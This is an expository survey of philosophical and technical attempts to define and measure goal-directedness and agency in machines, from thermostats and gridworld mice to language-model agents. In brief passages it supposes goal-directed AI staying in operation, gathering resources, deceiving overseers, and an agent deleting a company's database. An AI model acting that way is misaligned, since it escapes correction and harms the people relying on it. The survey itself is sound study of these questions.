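# Defining and detecting goal-directedness in artificial systems

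## What does it mean to say that a machine has a goal?

A system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. People easily attribute goals to one another and to animals, and economists and engineers attribute them to firms, robots and computer programs. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have tried to work out when such descriptions are correct, how to make them exact and how to test them. These questions have become more practical since language models began taking actions as well as generating text.

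People can say "it is trying to" about a stone rolling down a hill, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees, or a language-model agent fixing a software bug. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it takes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, sees the result, and then takes the next action. Saying that the stone is trying to reach the valley adds nothing to what slope and gravity already explain, and it misleads when the stone stops in a hollow partway down. Saying that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees does help predict what it will do when somebody opens a window, but the rule "heat on below 20, off above" is just as short and works just as well. No rule that short exists for the software agent. Someone who knows that the agent is trying to make a failing test pass can predict that it will look for the faulty function,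 and that it will find a substitute if a library is missing, even if they can't predict any line of the code it will write.

Whether a machine has a goal matters for prediction and for safety. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) starts from the observation that our ability to predict complex agents depends on the goals we attribute to them. The safety concern is that, unlike a stone, a system that pursues an outcome looks for another way round when it meets an obstacle, and it may find one that its designers did not foresee. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives safety as a motive for a formal theory, because goal-directed behaviour can go wrong outside the conditions the designers had in mind, and very different goals can call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation.

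*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of an agent that seems to choose a means to an end. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid to a goal square, and in one version a locked door blocked the way. In all 100 runs the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal, though the prompt had already explained what the key and door were for. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Some of what looks like choosing a means to an end may therefore be just a tendency to pick up keys.

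Theories of agency also depend on what it means to have a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard theory in philosophy defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action explained by mental states such as goals. AI researchers have used the word "agent" more loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces it in the field's literature back to 1973 and finds no agreement on its meaning at any point since. Bent proposes that an agent must at least behave in a goal-directed way, have a lasting effect on its environment and keep some running record of the environment's state, which would exclude a chatbot that only reacts to the latest message.

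### A mouse on three squares

Much of the formal work on goals uses gridworlds, toy environments made of squares, and a very small one is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Kenton and colleagues put a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. Suppose the mouse cannot see the cheese but has learnt these odds from earlier rounds.

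A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Always go right" is a policy for the mouse, and so is "toss a coin".

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the system is supposed to favour. Here it gives 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

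- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that maximises expected utility goes right.

A *Markov decision process* extends this picture to many steps. It models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. In the grids of Arghal and colleagues, which have this form, the states are the squares, the actions are up, down, left and right, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that trains systems by reward, treats maximising this sum as a case of maximising expected utility.

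A *causal model* is a graph of variables, with a rule for how each one depends on its direct causes. For the mouse, an arrow runs from its choice to its position, and another from its position to its utility. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, or changes the rule that governs it. An experimenter might carry the mouse to the left-hand square whatever it chose, or might change the odds so that the cheese is on the left nine times in ten. Changing the odds swaps the two expected utilities, so a mouse whose goal is cheese should start going left once it learns of the change.

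Real behaviour is rarely so consistent. The mouse might go right only eight times in ten. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a probability distribution is. It is the sum of each option's probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With natural logarithms, a coin toss between left and right has an entropy of 0.69, an 80–20 split has 0.50, and a mouse that always goes right has 0. *Log-likelihood* scores a hypothesis by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a score nearer to zero means a better prediction. Over ten rounds with eight moves to the right, "the mouse tosses a coin" scores −6.9 and "the mouse goes right with probability 0.8" scores −5.0. The observed moves are about seven times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first.

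The 0.8 in that last hypothesis comes from the same ten rounds that the hypothesis then predicts. Taken further, fitting hypotheses to the behavior they are meant to predict could make the notion of a goal meaningless.

### Every behaviour maximises something

A random-number generator controls a robot's motors, making it jerk either its left arm or its right at each step. Nobody would say the robot is trying to do anything. But we can record ten steps and then define a utility function that gives one point for each step at which the robot makes the recorded movement and zero otherwise. By this standard the robot has behaved perfectly, because its own sequence scores ten and each of the other 1,023 possible sequences scores nine or less.

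This construction works for any policy. For a deterministic policy, let the utility U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after the history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores the maximum at every step, so no other policy can do better. (If a different action could prolong the run and so earn points later, U must also be 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy.) For a random policy, we can reward the sequence that actually occurred, as in the previous paragraph.

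The researcher Rohin Shah used a twitching robot to challenge a common inference in writing about AI risk, from *coherence arguments* to the conclusion that very capable systems will have goals, possibly dangerous ones. According to these arguments, whatever a system cares about, it does best to put consistent numbers on those things and maximise the expected sum. But the twitching robot maximises expected utility too. The inference also needs the premise that the system cares about outcomes in the world, which does not follow from consistency alone. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates Shah's objection and replies, as its title indicates, that there is a pressure towards goals, which is a weaker claim than that they must appear.

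Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the mathematics. Every object perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever the object brings about. On this view, the important question is whether it is a good idea for an observer to model the object that way. It is not for the robot, because the utility function only copies the list of twitches already observed, so an observer can't use it to predict the eleventh.

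Any definition of goal-directedness has to avoid this result, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Researchers usually penalise complicated goals, restrict which variables a goal may concern, or test whether the goal still predicts behaviour under changed conditions.

Penalising complexity works on the robot because ten random twitches take ten bits to write down, and a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches has to contain the same ten bits plus the instruction to reward them, so the goal doesn't shorten the description. "Get the cheese", however, is equally short whether the mouse makes ten moves or ten thousand. *Agents and Devices* (2018) applies this idea by computing how probable the observed actions would be under a given utility function, then averaging over all goals, with more weight on the simpler ones. It compares an agent, which acts for the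 sake of effects, with a *device*, which is described directly by its input-output rule with no mention of a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that very small problems leave nothing to compress, because a single choice between left and right takes one bit, however purposeful the chooser.

MacDermott and colleagues instead restrict the variables. Their utility functions can range over states of the world, such as where the robot ends up, and leave out its actions. Both twitches leave the robot where it was, so no preference about its position favours twitching one arm over the other, and its goal-directedness with respect to position is zero. But somebody has to choose the variables, and a system will look aimless if the one variable it steers is left out. If actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, which is why MacDermott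 and colleagues see little use in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test under changed conditions with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged by its behaviour, the rock is an optimal device for stopping water, but it does not adjust if someone widens the pipe. A firm that sets its prices for profit does adjust when its customers become more sensitive to price, provided it learns of the change. The mouse also adjusts if it turns left once the odds favour the left. The twitching robot keeps twitching the same way whatever anyone rearranges around it. The observer must fix the goal before changing the world, because someone can always extend a made-to-measure utility function to cover new behaviour once it has happened. The observer must also be able to change the world,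 which is easy in a simulation and much harder with a system already in use.

### Behaviour and mechanism

All these repairs attribute a goal based on what a system does or would do. A definition that relies only on this is *behavioural*, and under it the utility function need not exist anywhere inside the machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) states that the utility function defines the problem the designer has to solve, and that a program may solve this problem well without containing any representation of the function.

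A *mechanistic* definition is based on how the system computes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* counts a system as goal-directed if we can roughly separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues that goal. The essay uses honesty as an analogy. People are honest in the behavioural sense if they tend to tell the truth, and in the mechanistic sense if they value telling it.

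Two programs can solve the same maze in different ways. One may search, following a corridor until it ends, backing up to the last junction and trying the next opening. The other may contain only good rules of thumb for mazes of this kind. Both reach the exit, and an observer who sees only a few successful paths may be unable to tell which program produced them. The difference would show in a maze where the rules of thumb fail. Researchers disagree about whether reliable goal-directed behaviour across many environments eventually requires something like internal search.

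Current criteria for goal-directedness often mix claims about a system's internal processes with claims about its behaviour, so it helps to know which kind of definition a test relies on. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures and benchmarks, splits goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. Under intentionality, it gives a scale for purpose that starts at "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive". At the next level, a system can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at the level above that, it holds the goal within a single context. The bottom level combines a claim about the system's internals with a claim about its behaviour, but a maze-solver that uses only rules of thumb could reach the exit of every maze it meets without representing a goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy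 Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) is concerned with the opposite mistake, calling a system an agent based only on its outward performance and then assigning it moral responsibility or moral standing that its inner processes do not support.

### Competence, intelligence and consciousness

Having a goal is different from being able to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate this by replacing the mouse with a "cheese-craving stone", which cannot move and so would behave the same whether or not it craved cheese. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent chose optimal moves less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. This decline is better explained by the harder task than by the agent caring less about the goal square, and they warn that even consistent failure may reflect a limit of ability. Success can also mislead, since the rock blocks its pipe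 perfectly without having a goal.

A system can be intelligent without having a goal. It could predict the world accurately, including the effects of each possible intervention, and still pursue nothing because its motors run on random numbers. A mouse seeking cheese, by contrast, needs to know only which side the cheese is usually on.

Whether a machine has a goal is a separate question from whether it is conscious. The mouse's expected utilities don't refer to experience, and *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the general theory of agency, warns against inflating goal-directedness into conscious intention. The paper is also stricter than most AI researchers about where goals come from. It treats a goal assigned by a designer as only an external target, and holds that the most primitive real goal is to go on existing, which a self-maintaining organisation generates for itself. By that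 standard, the agent that repairs software serves its user's goal and has none of its own, however many obstacles it gets round. Bent accepts both objectives specified from outside and objectives that the system generates.

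## Which cases must a definition get right, and is there one property or several?

People won't trust a definition of goal-directedness on hard cases if it gets easy ones wrong. Philosophers and AI researchers have collected examples for testing definitions, including the stone, the pipe-blocking rock and the thermostat, and each is a problem for a different kind of definition.

| Case | What it tests | Usual verdict | Why people dispute it |
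|---|---|---|---|
| Stone rolling downhill | Whether a goal adds anything to physics | No goal | Hardly anyone does, though a made-to-measure utility function fits it perfectly |
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Whether a good result is enough | No goal | Judged by results alone, it is optimal |
| Bottle cap | Whether making a difference to the result is enough | No goal | The water stays in because of the cap, and somebody designed it for that |
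| Ball in a bowl | Whether recovering from disturbance is enough | No goal | It returns to the bottom after any push that leaves it in the bowl |
| Thermostat | Whether feedback is enough | Divided | The goal predicts its behaviour, but so does an equally short rule |
| Player that runs from a lookup table | Whether the internals matter | Divided | Its moves can match a planner's, but nothing in it compares one move with another |
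| Frozen game-playing policy, which no longer learns | Whether a system must be able to change its policy | Usually a goal | It copes with new positions but not with new rules |
| Evolution | Whether something has to contain the goal | Divided | It produces what looks like design, without foresight |
| Company | Whether a group can have a goal of its own | Usually a goal | Its staff may want different things |

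*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) uses a bottle cap to challenge a tempting definition of optimisation, which says that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than if the system did not exist or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water meets this definition because the water would evaporate or spill without it, but the cap is only a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay in. Filan admits that the example isn't decisive, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any goal, and one could add a rule to prefer the simpler description.

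Filan's liver is a better counterexample because it has no simple description. If it failed, Filan would earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make his bank balance much larger. Still, it would be odd to say the liver is optimising his bank balance.

Readers of the essay suggested fixes. One pointed out that optimisers produced both the cap and the liver, and proposed calling them "downstream" of an optimiser for the relevant quantity. Filan replied that natural selection would then be downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in far more conditions than an ordinary cap, including when someone tried to remove it.

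Reaching the same outcome from a wide range of conditions isn't enough either, as the ball in the bowl shows. Kenton and colleagues list Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system as any part of the world that moves predictably towards a few target states. The ball and a growing tree both fit it. Flint meant the class to be wider than that of goal-directed systems, so these cases don't count against the definition, but they show that having a goal takes something more. One of Filan's readers suggested that the system must sense the state of the world, have at least two available actions, and act on what it senses in a way that tends to raise the objective. A thermostat meets these conditions, but the cap doesn't, because it senses nothing and has only one option.

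The definition Filan attacked also excludes systems that it should include. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which a person freely chooses an action that somebody else would have forced on her had she chosen differently. Similarly, a chess program might have an equally strong program on standby to take over if it fails. Removing the first program wouldn't change the result, so by this definition it isn't optimising for a win, even though it is playing to win. The philosopher Tugby argues that it is generally difficult to define goal-directedness by what would happen in other circumstances without making the definition circular, trivial or open to counterexamples.

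Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system, so that people could tell, without running a program, whether it optimises. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes a 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, in which an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This rules out the cap, the ball and the lookup table. Read literally, it also seems to rule out evolution, since no population of animals contains a representation of fitness, yet Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimiser. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Goal-Directedness* is more lenient, allowing a goal-directed system in a simple world to get its goals from a lookup table.

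### Five tests from the literature

In 2021, Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness and extracted five tests for a definition. They did not endorse all five, but thought anyone proposing a definition should address them.

- *What may count as a goal.* Goals can't include every utility function, or the twitching robot would have one. They must come from a narrower class or be something else altogether, such as conditions stated in the system's own concepts.
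- *Explanatory value.* The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal should predict its behaviour, compared with a mechanical account.
- *Generalisation.* More goal-directed systems should adapt better to changes in their surroundings. Psychologists have long contrasted goal-directed control, which is flexible but takes effort, with habit, which is cheap and rigid.
- *Far-sightedness.* Goals should reach further into the future as goal-directedness increases. This requirement comes mostly from writers on AI safety, whose worries about systems that gather resources or deceive their overseers depend on systems that care about later consequences.
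- *Competence.* A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should move towards it.

Judging goal-directedness by explanatory value can conflict with treating ability beyond a minimum as irrelevant. Suppose a novice is desperate to win a game of chess, while a grandmaster is playing only to pass the time. "Wants to win" predicts the grandmaster's moves much better, so by explanatory value the grandmaster is more goal-directed. But if ability beyond a minimum is irrelevant, the novice should count as more goal-directed, because the novice cares more about winning.

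One answer, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that the novice and the grandmaster are equally goal-directed but have different beliefs about the board. Taking the novice's beliefs into account improves predictions of the novice's moves, but only if the observer can describe the novice's mistakes. With a long enough list of mistakes, any sequence of moves would look like an attempt to win. Comparing the players' efficiency doesn't settle the matter, because the grandmaster's greater efficiency also comes from skill.

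Shimi, Campolo and Collman considered two proposals especially promising. One counts a system as goal-directed if it is most efficiently described as maximising expected utility. The other, a formula by Vanessa Kosoy, gives a policy a score of at least *g* if, for some goal, every policy that does at least as well takes at least *g* more bits to describe than the goal and its accompanying assumptions about the world. This formula gives the twitching robot almost no credit for its tailor-made goal, but it does not require a policy to be far-sighted.

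A critic of the review objected to collecting intuitions and preferred to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work. If there is none, the critic would conclude that the arguments are wrong. The reviewers replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no such definition exists, and that people who talk about goal-directedness seem to mean a cluster of similar concepts.

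### From a definition to a profile

If the word refers to a cluster, it may be better to list its parts than to look for one definition. Richard Ngo did this in 2020 with six traits, all of them matters of degree:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that what it does has effects there.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
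- *Consequentialism*: it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: effects that are far away or far in the future influence its choice.
- *Coherence*: its parts work together on the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A pocket calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist, since it routes drivers around traffic jams. A model trained only on third-person data might understand a great deal about the world but lack self-awareness. People lack coherence when they are torn between two aims. Self-awareness is the most disputable trait, since a mouse can look for cheese without any idea of itself, and Shimi, Campolo and Collman found the trait in no other account of goal-directedness.

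Ngo uses "agency" and "goal-directedness" almost interchangeably. Later profiles treat goal-directedness as one part of agency and add traits that depend on the system's situation. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use four:

- *Goal-directedness*: how far the system acts as if somebody had built or trained it for a measurable objective.
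- *Underspecification*: how far it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- *Long-term planning*: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text. A system that does all of this when given only the topic has more agency. Chan and colleagues deny agency to many factory robots that run unaided for long periods, because those robots affect only the product they are making.

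In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung keeps planning and goal-directedness but divides goal-directedness into two grades. A system has the minimal grade if it seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them against disturbance, so that attributing a goal to it helps to predict, understand or control it. It has the higher grade if it represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to work out which action is best. Dung's other three traits are autonomy, efficacy and intentionality. Autonomy means starting to act without a prompt and, at higher levels, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy means affecting the world without anyone's help. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which Dung suggests a system does if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons.

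Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, are mainly interested in regulation. They grade systems from 0 to 5 on four traits:

- *Autonomy*: the capacity to act without outside direction.
- *Efficacy*: the ability to perceive an environment and change it, with higher grades for larger effects and for physical environments.
- *Goal complexity*: how long and branching a course of action the system can manage in pursuit of a goal, including subgoals and trade-offs.
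- *Generality*: the range of tasks it can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, the Go program, grades of 3, 1, 2 and 1, and a chess engine should get the same. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent baseline for language-model agents. To be included, each of its 30 widely used products had to reach at least grade 3 for autonomy, make at least three tool calls unaided, have write access to a computer and cope with vague instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had already given Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, grades of 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it could use tools, and a current agent should get at least those.

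| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 or 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Language-model agent, 2026 | 3 or 4 | 3 or more | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The thermostat's autonomy grade depends on how one reads the scale. It could be 1 because the thermostat automates a single task, or 4 because it can do that task all winter without supervision. Its efficacy grade is 3 because even a small effect on a physical environment earns that grade, so it scores above the chess engine and may equal the language-model agent. This ranking makes some sense for a regulator, since a faulty heater can do more damage than a lost chess game, but it has little to do with how far the thermostat's behaviour is organised around an outcome.

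The language-model agent is hard to classify for a different reason. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical environments, and environments that a system can influence only through people. An agent that deletes a company's database fits none of these categories well, because it needs no human intermediary and handles no physical object.

Scores also depend on whose profile one uses. Dung gives a chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness, since attributing the goal "capture the opponent's queen" to it can help to predict its moves. But Dung counts planning only if the system has learnt which steps are useful for later ones. An engine that learnt by playing would meet this criterion, but one with hand-written rules would not, even if it searched twenty moves ahead.

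### Do the traits go together?

Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as a precondition for the other four traits. Dung denies that a robot moving at random has real autonomy, even if it starts by itself and knocks things over, because it has no goals to pursue independently. The other four traits can in principle occur in any combination. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has high levels of every trait except efficacy. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses rigid preferences, independent operation and persistent goals as its three dimensions, to describe agency separately from intelligence.

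In practice the traits may still increase together. Dung expects planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence. Ngo thinks that intelligence makes all six traits easier to acquire but that a system won't develop them unless its training selects for them.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about coherence in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave language models the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias, which is consistent error, and variance, which is error that varies between attempts. If a model's wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are always B, the error is mostly bias, and if they are spread over B, C and D, much of it is variance. They measure incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so this measure can rise even when a model makes fewer mistakes.

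They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software repair and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even between attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent and sometimes less, though that trend was noisy. In a separate survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it.

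Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they measure errors against the answer the researchers wanted, so a system that pursued an unwanted goal in a different way on each attempt could show high variance and be wrongly classed as incoherent. The results still suggest that coherence doesn't simply come with capability, which is a reason to list coherence separately in a profile.

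### What a single number would lose

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, suggests thinking of agency in several dimensions instead of looking for a canonical definition. *Active Inference* (2026) objects to ladders of autonomy, such as the levels for self-driving cars, because they treat several dimensions as one. But Dung allows us to say that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every trait and higher on some.

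By that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has more agency than AlphaGo on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades. But neither Claude nor a Waymo self-driving car has more agency than the other, because Waymo, with grades of 4, 4, 4 and 2, scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Adding up the grades would put Waymo ahead by 14 to 13, but the two tie at 16 if generality counts double, and Claude leads by 19 to 18 if it counts triple. The ranking therefore depends on the weight someone chooses for generality. With an autonomy grade of 4, the thermostat would even beat the chess engine by 9 to 7.

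A yes-or-no answer doesn't require weighting the traits. Staufer and colleagues require a minimum on every trait before a product enters their index. Bent also sets minimum requirements, then grades qualifying systems on environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. But thresholds discard differences too, since a system that barely qualifies gets the same "yes" as one far above every minimum.

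A single number is easier to defend for goal-directedness than for agency as a whole. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a system's profile changes with its tools and how people deploy it. If a user removes a software agent's write access while it is looking for a bug, its efficacy falls, but it may keep looking just as persistently. Autonomy, efficacy and generality mostly concern what a system can do, or what people let it do, in pursuit of a goal. A single number can measure goal-directedness if someone first specifies the goal, so the same chess engine could score high for checkmate and zero for keeping a room warm.

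## Is feedback control enough for purpose?

The thermostat is a hard case because, unlike a stone or a bottle cap, it measures how far the room is from a target and acts to shrink the difference. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used it to explain purpose in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

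Rosenblueth and colleagues classify a thing's behaviour, meaning any change in it relative to its surroundings, without considering what is inside it. Behaviour is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy, which excludes the motion of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A roulette wheel has no purpose in this sense, and neither does a clock, which runs in an orderly way but not towards any final state. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose of its own, whereas a gun only serves its owner's and can just as well fire at random.

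Purposeful behaviour counts as *teleological* if signals from the goal keep correcting it. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify, because it is over before a signal could alter it. Teleological behaviour may also be *predictive*. A cat chasing a mouse predicts, because it runs to where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever attracts it. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

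The scheme isn't entirely consistent, because the essay also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which leaves the snake's status unclear. But the scheme does remove the old worry that purpose would make the future cause the present, since the torpedo turns in response to a signal it is receiving now.

### One loop, with numbers

*The Things We Do* uses the example of cruise control, which keeps a car at a steady speed. Suppose the driver sets it to 65 miles per hour and the car then meets a hill that would slow it to 55 if the throttle did not change. For each mile per hour below 65, the controller adds enough throttle to raise the speed by nine miles per hour.

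The car settles at 64, where the shortfall of one mile per hour produces the nine miles per hour of extra speed needed to bring it up from 55. A small error has to remain, because with no error the controller would add no extra throttle. This loop has a *gain* of −9, where the minus sign means that the action opposes the error. One-tenth of the disturbance gets through. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, estimated a gain of at least −30 for most practised people keeping a marker still on a screen, which lets through about 3% of the disturbance.

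The car settles at a steady speed only if the throttle responds slowly enough. Suppose the throttle moves one-twentieth of the way to the controller's setting each second. At 55 miles per hour, the controller calls for 90 more, but the throttle delivers only 4.5, so the car reaches 59.5. It reaches 61.75 a second later and 62.9 the second after that, and it eventually settles at 64. If the throttle instead moves a quarter of the way each second, the speeds are 55, 77.5, 43.75 and 94.4, and the swings keep growing.

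Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light. The machine overshoots, corrects more strongly in the other direction, and repeats this until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips. Both the machine and the patients have a goal they never reach.

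A crossed wire would ruin the cruise control too, because the controller would then speed the car up whenever it was going too fast. In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the *homeostat*, a machine that could recover from this kind of fault. It had four electrically connected units, each with a magnet on a pivot. When a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit changed the unit's settings at random and kept changing them until all four magnets settled. The homeostat adjusted its own feedback as well as its output, though it could not work out which settings would help.

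### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor rejected nearly all of this. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that the 1943 essay never defines "correlation" and that, by its definition, a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This last objection is the most serious, because everything ends up in some relation to something else, including a stone at the foot of a hill.

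Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They held that purpose shows in what a thing does. One of their examples, which *The Things We Do* quotes, is a car chasing a man down a road. An observer would analyse the chase in the same way whether a person or a mechanism was steering. They also held that the designer's intention does not settle what a thing's purpose is. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their case of a weapon that is organised to kill innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended.

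The weapon is a good answer to the objection that human purposes have been assumed from the start, because its goal differs from the one its designer intended. But the observer still needs a rule for deciding which of the states the weapon's flight might end in is the goal. Taylor gave his own account only after Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he had offered none. It relied on desires and beliefs, though he allowed that these could be unconscious. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that neither side had examined the concept of feedback itself.

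### Plasticity, persistence and the marble in the bowl

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel looked for such a rule in how a system behaves. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if the system can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) repeats Sommerhoff's example of a rat that has learnt to run through a maze to food and swims there when the maze is flooded. Behaviour is *persistent* if the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. On this view, a goal depends on how a system is organised now, so a machine that came together by accident could have one without having been designed or naturally selected.

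Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent too, and so is a pendulum that air resistance brings to rest.

Nagel therefore added that the variables governing the behaviour must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A pendulum fails this test because the laws of nature fix the force pulling the bob back once its angle is given. Gravity pulls it back with 17% of its weight at 10 degrees from the vertical and 34% at 20 degrees. Nagel contrasts this with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine, spread as it speeds up, and close the steam valve as they spread. Only the way the machine is put together links the engine's speed to the spread of the arms, so if someone disconnects the governor, any speed is compatible with any spread.

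A working governor also fails Nagel's condition that the variables be independent, because its arms are built to follow the engine's speed. Nagel amended the condition to ignore any link that the system itself creates. Bedau replies in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble then passes too. Shattering the bowl breaks the link between the marble's displacement and the force that returns it, just as disconnecting the governor breaks the link between the engine's speed and the arms.

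Other readings of the condition also fail. If it requires two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, since local temperature alters the band's length. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the bob. But it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, a standard example of a goal-directed system, because each responds to the blood and not to the other. Bedau blames these failures on the whole approach of defining goals without mentioning value.

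That conclusion may be too quick, because the 1943 requirement of active behaviour already excludes the marble. The push that sends it up the side of the bowl also supplies the energy for its return, whereas a steam engine draws on its own boiler. But applying this requirement depends on knowing where the system ends. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, imagines a gas in two chambers, with a tiny demon who works the door between them and lets molecules pass only to the left. The molecules end up on the left wherever they start, so the gas seems to have a goal, but only if the observer leaves the demon out of the system.

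### The cat at the mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two problems for cybernetic definitions of purpose, using the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The first is the *missing goal-object*. If a goal is a correlation with some other object, the cat has nothing to be correlated with, yet it is plainly waiting for a mouse. The second is the *multiplicity of goals*. If we no longer require the behaviour to succeed, the same crouch fits many goals, such as catching a bird.

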